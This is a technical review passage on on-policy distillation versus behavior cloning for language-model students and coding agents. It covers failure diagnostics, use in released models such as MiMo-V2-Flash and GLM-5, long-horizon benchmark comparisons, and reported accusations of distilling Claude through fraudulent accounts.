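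Li and colleagues also tested their students on 100 SWE-Gym tasks held out from training. The 8B student solved 12 after cloning, 16 after OPD and 19 after DAgger, which agrees with the main result. The 4B student solved 15, 16 and 17, so each step was a difference of one task. These tasks also come from public GitHub issues, so they may have the same contamination.

### Whether the advantage grows with task length

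None of these agent studies breaks down its results by task length to test whether on-policy training helps more on longer tasks, as the theory of compounding error predicts. Across the studies, the gain was larger on the shorter tasks. OPD beat cloning by 21 to 34 points on ALFWorld, where tasks take at most 30 turns, and by 1 to 3 points on software tasks that can take 80 turns or more. But the teachers, students and kinds of task all differed, so this isn't strong evidence against the theory.

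Lauffer and colleagues come closest to measuring the drift that the theory describes. They had a cloned student and its expert each attempt 10 repair tasks 50 times, and used another model to turn every history into a list of numbers. The distance between the student's histories and the expert's dipped slightly over the first 10 turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between two random groups of the expert's own sessions stayed low throughout. So the student's states move away from the expert's as a session gets longer, but the measurement doesn't show how many failures result, because two agents can take different routes to the same fix.

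The same team varied the turn at which the expert took over. Training on takeovers in turns 0 to 6 gave a score of 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. Later takeovers start from states further from the expert's usual path, so this is the order we would expect from covariate shift. However, the difference between the lowest and highest scores is only eight issues out of 500.

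A direct test could take two agents with the same starting model and teacher, one trained by behavior cloning and the other by on-policy distillation, and compare them on increasingly long chains of unrelated ALFWorld chores. The chores would be equally hard, but the agent would start each one with a longer history of its own mistakes.

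## Diagnostic studies of why on-policy distillation fails

On-policy distillation (OPD) trains the student on text the student wrote itself. This text may be out of distribution for the teacher, which has to score prefixes it would never have written, some of which contain mistakes it would never have made.

*O$^2$PD* (2026) measured how much a student's text lowers its teacher's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Working alone, the student, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 73.8% of the problems, and the teacher, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion, solved 85.8%. When the teacher had to finish responses that the student had begun, its accuracy fell further the more the student had written. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over just before the last token can't change the answer, so its accuracy must approach the student's. The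 decline matters for training if it starts early, or if the teacher's scores also become misleading.

OPD can also fail when the teacher assesses the student's tokens well, because scoring only the sampled tokens discards most of the information in the teacher's probabilities. If making better use of the same teacher's probabilities fixes the failure, the estimator or the loss caused it. Otherwise, the more likely cause is reliance on that teacher.

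### Faults in the estimator and the loss

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, identified three ways OPD on sampled tokens goes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math, using a teacher that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same model.

- Most sampled tokens get a negative reward. This is partly built in, because the average reward over the tokens the student might write is minus the reverse KL, which is never positive. The few positive rewards then have a large influence, and they can go to filler words that do little for the answer.
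- The teacher can go on approving of a response after it has drifted into repetition.
- The models may split the same text into different tokens, or end a response with different markers. The teacher then gives a low score to a token whose meaning is right.

Of these problems, only the high probability assigned to repetition clearly comes from the teacher. Fu and colleagues' main repair, *top-K matching*, compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the K tokens that the teacher rates most likely at each position. They combined it with top-p sampling, which stops the student from generating its least likely tokens. They also tried masking the troublesome special tokens so that training ignores them. The table gives average scores on five math benchmarks. The student scored 28.2 before distillation, and the teacher scored 56.0.

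| Training | Math only | Math alternating with household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token OPD | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Sampled-token OPD, masked | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Top-K matching | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Top-K matching, masked | 41.5 | 38.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is a relative increase over sampled-token OPD without masking, from 34.8 to 41.7 (6.9 points) in the right-hand column. The gain over the masked version is 5.1 points. It is 1 point when the student trained on math alone, so masking a few special tokens solved most of the problem in that setting. Top-K matching also depended on top-p sampling. Without it, the student scored 17.7% on AIME'24, below the 20.4% of ordinary sampled-token OPD. When both methods used top-p sampling, top-K matching scored 23.6% and sampled-token OPD scored 21.6%.

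*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) showed how a single mismatched token can make on-policy distillation collapse. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, used different tokens to end a response. Training lowered the probability of the student's end token but barely raised that of the teacher's, so the student lost its ability to stop, and its responses grew longer and more repetitive. Giving both models the same end token, or masking the loss at that token, eliminated the collapse.

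The student hardly ever wrote the teacher's marker, and even when a student does write such an unlikely token, OPD barely changes its probability. If the student samples a token with probability p and reward A, a small update with learning rate η changes that probability by an amount Δp, where

$$|A|\,p\,(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \frac{|\Delta p|}{\eta} \;\le\; 2\,|A|\,p\,(1-p)^2.$$

Suppose the teacher is almost certain of a token. If the student gives it a probability of 0.3, the reward is 1.2 and the probability rises by at least 0.18η. If the student gives it 0.0001, the reward is 9.2, but the probability rises by at most 0.0018η.

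The formula treats each position separately, but all positions share the network's weights. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that when an update included only one position, the token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its reward. With a full batch, it did so only about half the time, because updates for other positions interfered. In one batch, an end marker with a reward of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 selected positions had on each other.

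Their fix uses forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher favors, and ordinary OPD elsewhere. It raised average accuracy over sampled-token OPD by 1.4 to 2.5 points on math and 2.9 to 3.4 points on code, while making each training step at most 7% longer. Using forward KL at every position did no better than this mixture. The teacher was the same throughout, so the estimator and the loss function had caused the shortfall that the fix recovered.

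### Compatible habits and something new to teach

A better estimator doesn't help if the teacher is a poor match for the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this match in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with an *overlap ratio*. At each position in the student's text, they calculated what share of the student's 16 most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's 16 most likely.

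The main student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on responses from DeepSeek's R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the overlap rose from 72% to 91%, and the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap. The other teacher, R1-Distill-7B, was slightly better at math, but the overlap stagnated and the student didn't improve.

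The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Training on these tokens alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's 16 most likely tokens, while training only on the tokens that were not shared did much worse. OPD therefore seems to work mainly by adjusting the odds among tokens that are already plausible under both models. Sampled-token OPD also did about as well here as versions that compared 4, 16 or 64 tokens per position. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' results, but JustRL-1.5B was developed from the student itself, so fewer mismatches distorted the single-token scores.

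Li, Zuo and colleagues concluded that OPD works only if the teacher reasons in a way compatible with the student's and has capabilities that the student's own training didn't provide. To test compatibility, they compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores. The student, a base model, learned more from the one made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model than from the standard Qwen3-4B. The better teacher also overlapped more with the student at the start. To test new capability, they compared R1-Distill-7B with a version that had received further reinforcement learning, and the second was a much better teacher.

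One test ran distillation in reverse, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its earlier level. When R1-Distill-7B replaced that teacher, the student fell to about the same level along a nearly identical path, even though the new teacher scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. On the student's text, the 7B model's token probabilities evidently didn't reflect its higher score, and it behaved like the weaker model from its own family.

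In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OPD lets a student solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They found 73 problems from three years of AIME that their student, R1-Distill-1.5B, could solve at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. After OPD, given 256 attempts per problem, the student solved 65 of these with one teacher and 63 with the other, and it solved no new ones. It did become much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. However, both teachers were made by training the student with reinforcement learning, so they may have had few new solutions to pass on. A teacher with much broader knowledge would be a better test.

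Overlap is useful for monitoring a run, but it doesn't always track performance. Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results with prompts from the teacher's own training data, even though these prompts lowered the overlap ratio. In the collapse caused by mismatched end markers, overlap stayed high while the student repeated itself.

The usual fix for incompatibility is a *cold start*, in which the student is trained to clone the teacher's responses before OPD. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, then continued with OPD. The student had a higher overlap from the start and reached a higher final accuracy than with OPD alone, although it had also received much more training. Cui and colleagues found that, for the same pair of models, starting OPD from the fine-tuned student gave an average of 16.4% on four math competitions, compared with 10.2%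 from the base model.

### Learning signals that vanish

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied runs in which the student stopped getting closer to the teacher while the two still differed greatly. Each run lasted 200 updates. In the table, "after RL" means after further reinforcement learning, and the loss is an approximate reverse KL.

| Student and task | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain, points | Gap closed |
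|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Same model after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, math | Same model after RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, math | R1-Distill-7B after RL | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, math | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |

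By the final update, the loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% with the two teachers derived from the student, but by only 25.1% with the five larger teachers. A student can still learn well when the loss stalls. The largest accuracy gain, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher that the student never came close to matching.

To find out why the loss stalled, Zhao and colleagues treated training as a continuous process and derived the rate at which the loss L falls:

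$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)L, \qquad \mu = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}.$$

Here g is the gradient that OPD follows on the student's current prefixes, so μ measures the strength of the learning signal relative to the remaining loss. α measures how the loss is affected by the student moving to new prefixes as it changes. If α is positive, the new prefixes make the loss fall faster, and if α is below −1, they make it rise.

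With larger teachers, the estimate of μ dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. The student's changing prefixes did not consistently explain this. 1 + α was positive at 19 of 20 checkpoints in the code run with Qwen3-14B, but at only 12 or 13 of 20 in two math runs, where changing prefixes may have slowed learning further. These estimates are noisy, and they describe how the signal weakens without explaining why.

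The estimator doesn't seem to cause the failure. For the Qwen3-1.7B student, Zhao and colleagues found that using the full vocabulary instead of 16 tokens, or eight responses per prompt instead of one, made little difference. The teacher's overall scoring of responses wasn't obviously bad either in Li, Zuo and colleagues' failed run. R1-Distill-7B gave a random correct response a higher average reward than a random incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher, JustRL-1.5B. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's rewards push the weights in different directions at different positions and partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

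The distance between the teacher's weights and the student's may also matter. The two teachers trained from the student had weights that differed from the student's by only 0.03% and 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, OPD keeps reducing the loss when the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's. The theorem doesn't cover a larger teacher, because a larger model has a different set of weights.

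A cold start did not restore the signal. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the student reached 40.2% after fine-tuning and OPD, compared with 42.7% after OPD alone. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the figures were 22.6% and 22.7%. These results most likely conflict with those of Li, Zuo and colleagues because that study started from a base model, whereas these students had already learned to answer questions in a format similar to the teacher's. A cold start may help mostly by teaching format, including how to end a response. If so, it fixes a mismatch that makes OPD unstable but does not fix the vanishing signal.

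### Correcting an error or continuing it

A wrong final answer can go unpenalized when it follows from an earlier error, as in Thinking Machines Lab's frying-pan question. Suppose a problem asks for three times the sum of 17 and 25. The correct answer is 126, but the student writes "17 + 25 = 32, and 32 × 3 = 96. The answer is 96."

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
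|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| 96, as the product | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| 96, as the answer | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

The final answer gets a small positive reward. Counting later rewards toward earlier tokens wouldn't help, because the later rewards here are positive and would slightly shrink the penalty on "32", to −2.66.

This does little harm if training soon stops the student from writing "32". But if the student keeps making the mistake, training also makes it more confident in the steps that follow, and it never learns to go back and check the sum.

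After the mistake, a good teacher might put some probability on "Wait". *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after a failed prefix as a mixture, in which one part continues the error and the other turns back. Reverse KL, the usual loss, passes on very little of the second part. Suppose that after "32" the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and continuing a probability of 0.7, while the student gives "Wait" only 0.001. Forward KL would then push up the student's score for "Wait" about 50 times as hard as reverse KL. The risk of forward KL is that it forces the student toward text very unlike what it normally writes.

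Sometimes the teacher favors the student's error instead of correcting it. Fu and colleagues give an example in which the student fell into a loop and the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens high probability. Once text has repeated several times, another repetition is the natural prediction. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that their teacher rarely looped when answering alone, but looped more often when continuing a student's response from around where repetition began. No estimator can fix this, because the teacher's full distribution favors the loop.

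Cui and colleagues ranked responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before any distillation, by the average reward from the teacher, Qwen3-4B. The top-ranked responses were more often overlong and repetitive, and hardly any were correct. After on-policy distillation, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the limit and none were severely repetitive, so a teacher can reward behavior that it almost never produces.

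Masking the responses that hit the limit improved average accuracy by 3.1 points with this teacher, 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.6 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Mismatched end markers may have caused some of the original collapse, since the student was the same base model that Zhang, Liao and colleagues used, with a teacher from the same family. A response that never ends avoids the penalty for ending with the wrong marker.

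Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when most of the training text contains errors. They selected 904 math problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time and trained it on them with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student moved closer to the teacher throughout training, but its accuracy on held-out problems didn't improve. Accuracy fell in all eight setups they counted (reported p = 0.0078). The same training code raised a weaker student's score on grade-school math from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a bug is unlikely to be the cause.

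The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Two of the eight setups weren't on-policy distillation, since one had no teacher and the other imitated reference solutions. The five most comparable setups give a p-value of 0.063, which assumes they are independent even though they shared a 30-problem benchmark. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three tests, and three training runs of one setup changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The results make a large benefit from training on hard problems unlikely here, but they don't establish how much harm it does.

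In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) found evidence to the contrary. At many points in a student's response, they sampled enough continuations to estimate how often each possible next token led to a correct answer. From this they calculated the update that would most improve the student's chance of success, and scored how closely its direction matched that of the OPD update, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

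On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score was 0.058 on incorrect responses and 0.001 on correct ones. The same pattern held for a smaller student, on other questions and in four AIME problems. The teacher's guidance was therefore more useful on incorrect responses, though only slightly useful on average. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 0.8.

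Both findings can be true, because an incorrect response includes the point where the student went wrong, and advice is valuable there. Armandpour and colleagues also left out points where every measured continuation had the same success rate, which excludes prefixes from which the student can no longer recover. Their method therefore shows that a teacher can help before an attempt is lost. The loops are an example of what can happen after that.

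### Decay with depth and position bias

If the teacher's feedback is best before the student makes an error, late tokens should be less useful for training than early ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried six limits on response length. Limits of 500 and 1,000 tokens gave the student too little to learn from, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, performance leveled off or declined, and the student became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices first became erratic at the end of its responses, and this spread toward the beginning over later updates.

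They also had the teacher take over from student responses that ran past 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Using only very long responses probably exaggerates the decline, because in many of them the student had presumably already gone wrong. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined correct and incorrect responses separately and found a marked decline along the incorrect ones. It proposes training on the whole response when the student succeeds but only on the opening when it fails.

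*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared training on early and late tokens. A 0.6-billion-parameter student learned about as much from scores on the first 30% of each response as from scores on all of it, and almost nothing from scores on the last 30%. One possible reason is that scores on late tokens are unreliable. Another is that the student has more to learn early on. *O$^2$PD* found that student and teacher disagreed most in the opening, and that training on the first 20% of each response also raised their overlap on the later tokens. If training on the opening also improves the rest of the response, late tokens can contribute little even when the teacher scores them reliably.

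*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes a fix that gives the first token 1.5 times the normal weight and lowers the weight toward 1 as disagreement with the teacher accumulates. The method mainly speeds up learning. Its headline gain of 6.9 points on AIME 2025 came after only 10 training steps, and the lead fell to 1.7 points by the end of training. Averaged over math and code benchmarks, the final gains were between 0.9 and 1.9 points across two teachers and three student sizes.

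Shorter responses and lower weights for late tokens are riskier for an agent, because its sessions can run far beyond 16,000 tokens and it will need to recover from some mistakes no matter how well it starts.

Other fixes try to make the teacher more useful on the student's text. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) has the teacher write short continuations from selected points in the student's response. The teacher's entropy generally fell as it wrote, though greater certainty doesn't guarantee correctness. Each extra token also takes the training text further from what the student would write, so long continuations bring back the problem OPD was meant to solve. The agent experiments support the general idea, since the best results often came from letting the teacher write the next turn after a student's history.

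*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead changes the teacher. Before ordinary OPD, it uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct answers from prefixes the student wrote. This targets the teacher's weakness directly, but it requires tasks with checkable answers and access to the teacher's weights. Zhao and Yu's method for agents also retrains the teacher, but differently.

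A developer can also avoid the problem by having the student continue from prefixes that the teacher wrote. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) found that this beat ordinary OPD on math when the gap between teacher and student was large. On search tasks, where the teacher remained reliable after the student's mistakes, the two methods tied. In the same study, the student did worse when a stronger model wrote the prefixes and the teacher stayed the same. A prefix's similarity to the teacher's own writing therefore seems to matter separately from its quality.

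## Long-horizon ability in released models trained partly by imitation

On-policy distillation (OPD) works least well when the teacher is much larger than the student and behaves differently. Developers of released models mostly avoid this case by making several copies of one model, training each copy with reinforcement learning on a different set of skills, and then using OPD to combine those skills in a single model. The student and its teachers start out identical, and the teachers acquire the skills that the student copies through reinforcement learning.

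### MiMo-V2-Flash and its specialist teachers

Xiaomi gives unusually useful numbers in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). MiMo-V2-Flash is an open-weight model with 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for any one token. After pretraining, Xiaomi trained it in three stages:

1. The model cloned millions of responses, including agent sessions, that Xiaomi's own specialized models had written.
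2. Separate copies went through reinforcement learning on coding, search, tool use, math and other areas. The coding copy practiced in about 120,000 software environments.
3. The fine-tuned model attempted tasks from all these areas, and the teacher for each area scored its tokens.

The table compares the student with the best available teacher on each test. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service with tools, and BrowseComp consists of questions that take a lot of web searching to answer.

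| Test | Student before OPD | Best teacher | Student after OPD | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| Tau2-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

On software repair, this amounts to comparing three methods on one base model. Cloning alone reached 67.8%, cloning followed by reinforcement learning reached 74.2%, and cloning followed by OPD reached 73.4%. The last two differ by only four of the 500 issues, so the student got nearly everything that reinforcement learning had added. For the small coding agents, whose teachers were larger models, plain OPD closed less than a third of the gap, as one would expect from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues' diagnostic runs.

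BrowseComp is the exception. After OPD, the student was still a weaker search agent than its best teacher, which had been trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The student's training mixture may have included too few search tasks, or what it learned from the other teachers may have conflicted with what this one taught. Combining teachers also lowered the score on a creative-writing test from 90.1 to 86.2, where no teacher was better than the student itself.

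OPD may not deserve all the credit for the gains. By default, Xiaomi adds a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt to the teacher's score for each token:

$$A_i = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_i)} + \alpha\,A_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The student was therefore still doing some reinforcement learning while it imitated its teachers. This could explain how it outperformed them on some tests, since imitation alone would not be expected to take a student past its teacher. Running the last stage again with α = 0 would show how much the outcome reward contributed. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar last stage, also with outcome rewards, for the successor, MiMo-V2.5. The teachers in that stage include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it into unfamiliar text.

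### GLM-5 and the later releases

Zhipu AI (Z.AI) uses OPD mainly to undo forgetting. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company's 744-billion-parameter model went through fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. Each round can weaken skills learned in earlier ones. In the final stage, the model trains on its own responses, which are scored by checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages. This resembles Thinking Machines Lab's much smaller experiment, which restored a model's ability to follow instructions. The stated aim is to recover skills from fine-tuning and from the reasoning and general rounds, so OPD may have contributed little directly to GLM-5's agent skills.

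To limit compounding error, Zhipu's fine-tuning stage keeps sessions in which the agent made a mistake and corrected it, but excludes the mistaken steps from the loss so that the model learns the correction but not the mistake. Lauffer and colleagues had found that training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all the benefit of having an expert take over.

On-policy distillation had become common by the second half of 2026. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists it as part of the training of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, KAT-Coder-V2 and DeepSeek-V4, which used more than ten teachers and compared their probabilities with the student's over the full vocabulary. Six technical reports published between August and November 2026 describe it as a main stage of training: *Motif 3*, *Intern-S2-Preview*, *IQuest-Q1*, *Muse Glimmer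 30B*, *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Micius-Flash*.

| Release | Teachers | How the student learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3* | Seven specialists, six trained with reinforcement learning | Scores on sampled tokens, with no outcome rewards |
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | A reasoning expert and an agent expert | Brief cloning of the experts' sessions, then OPD |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Four experts, one of them for long coding and cybersecurity tasks | Scores on sampled tokens, with a cap on their size |
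| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | The larger model Muse Spark | OPD between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | An agent expert and an alignment expert | Reverse KL over the full vocabulary |
| *Micius-Flash* | Four specialists | Forward KL over the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with the rest lumped together |

Several of these choices match the fixes from the diagnostic studies. IQuest-Q1's cap limits the damage from extreme scores, such as those for mismatched end markers, and Micius-Flash's forward KL can teach the student tokens it rarely generates. The developers disagree about how many teachers to use. The Intern team used two because its preliminary tests suggested that training many narrow teachers took a lot of resources and added little.

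Motif 3's design best isolates the effect of imitation, because its developer turned off all grading by the environment during distillation, so the student learned only from the teachers' token scores at that stage. But six of the seven teachers had learned from graded attempts, so the final model still depends indirectly on reinforcement learning.

Muse Glimmer is the only one of the six whose teacher is a larger model. Its developer found that adding OPD between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning consistently improved the final results. This is good evidence that OPD provides a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how well the student could act before that stage. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found instead that the advantage of training on the student's own text didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. That study used different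 models and tasks, and it compared OPD with more cloning, while Muse Glimmer's developer compared it with no extra stage.

### From copied style to copied problem-solving

Three years earlier, imitation had looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data heavily covered the task. The models had learned to write in a confident, well-organized style without becoming more accurate. The researchers concluded that improving the base model would help far more than adding imitation data.

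Later students copied reasoning traces or agents' sessions, which, unlike chat answers, show the steps that led to a conclusion. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored high on AIME, and copying style doesn't explain that score because each AIME answer is a number that is either right or wrong. After cloning alone, MiMo-V2-Flash resolved two thirds of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36% for Lauffer and colleagues' cloned student in 2025.

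But the 2023 conclusion about base models may still be right. MiMo-V2-Flash started from a far stronger base than any Gudibande and colleagues had, and developers now include agent data in earlier stages of training. Zhipu, for instance, trained GLM-5 on long agent sessions before fine-tuning began. A high score after cloning could therefore mean either that the student learned a great deal from its teacher's sessions, or that it already had the ability and a few thousand sessions would have been enough to bring it out.

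### Do open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks?

GLM-5's developers evaluated it on long software tasks alongside Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. In the chained evaluation, the agent makes a series of changes to one codebase, each starting from the code left by the previous change. The tests for earlier changes keep running, so they can show when a later change breaks earlier work. The score is the share of individual changes that pass.

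| Test | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right file in a large codebase | 65.6% | 64.5% | +1.1 |
| Backend changes, one at a time | 25.8% | 26.9% | −1.1 |
| SWE-rebench (recent GitHub issues) | 42.1% | 43.8% | −1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 80.9% | −3.1 |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 43.2% | 50.6% | −7.4 |
| Chained changes | 52.3% | 61.6% | −9.3 |

Zhipu attributes the gap on chained changes to compounding, because a poor edit can silently break later work. The explanation is plausible, and the gap is the largest in the table. But the gap on CyberGym, where tasks aren't chained, is nearly as large, so GLM-5 might simply be weaker at the kind of change the chains contain. If compounding is the cause, scores by position in the chain should show a small gap at the start that grows with each change.

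Another of Zhipu's tests suggests that a model can fall behind on complete tasks just by making small, scattered mistakes. When the agents built websites with the Vue framework, GLM-5 met 77.1% of the individual requirements and Claude 74.3%, yet GLM-5 completed only 32.7% of whole projects, against Claude's 46.9%. GLM-5's misses were therefore spread over more projects than Claude's. If one mistake had been causing others, GLM-5's misses should have been more concentrated than Claude's.

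GLM-5 also did well on Vending-Bench 2, a very long task in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It finished with $4,432, compared with $2,377 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with $4,967 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591.

None of these comparisons is between a student and its teacher, because the teachers Zhipu names for OPD are GLM-5's own earlier checkpoints. The independent measurements don't compare students with their teachers either. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous ability as frontier models from late 2024. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's finding that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from November 2025 had a horizon of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

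A model with a shorter horizon will nearly always fall further behind on longer tasks, whatever its training. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, agents with horizons of one hour and four hours would complete 84% and 96% of 15-minute tasks, but 6% and 50% of four-hour tasks. Evidence of a special weakness on long tasks would have to be a success rate that falls unusually fast as tasks get longer. Kimi K2's two horizons correspond to a k of about 0.84 in Hamilton's formula, within the range Hamilton found for the best models. So its success rate didn't fall unusually fast, though two points from one fitted curve are weak evidence.

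*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, another LessWrong post, estimates from METR's data how many attempts a Chinese model would need to match a leading American one. For most pairs the estimate was two, so on tasks where the American model succeeds half the time, the Chinese model succeeds at least 29% of the time. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level, where the tasks are longer than at the 80% level. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that they are not and that a second attempt would often repeat the first failure.

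By October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview on a difficult task with many dependent steps. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers, who tested several models on 100 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials, Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. With so few successes, 4% and 6% are hard to tell apart. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is more informative, but we can't tell from this result how much of it came from imitation.

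### Accusations of copying through public interfaces

American developers say that rivals have copied agent skills from their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

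The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put Alibaba's training queries at 151 million. By then, Anthropic blamed seven labs, including Xiaomi, the maker of MiMo, according to a news report in ThePrint. The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms, including Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

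Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, when Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. After the US government accused Moonshot in July, China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

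*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, calls the Chinese founders politically foolish for taking the risk. It also argues that Anthropic uses one label for three different things (breach of contract, fake accounts and the forwarding of users' requests) to get training on model outputs outlawed.

If the counts are right, the accused firms had plenty of material. If every exchange was one turn of an 80-turn coding session, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make about 160,000 sessions, more than 50 times as many as Lauffer and colleagues used. DeepSeek's 150,000 would make fewer than 2,000. Many exchanges were surely something else, since Anthropic also describes single prompts asking for data analysis.

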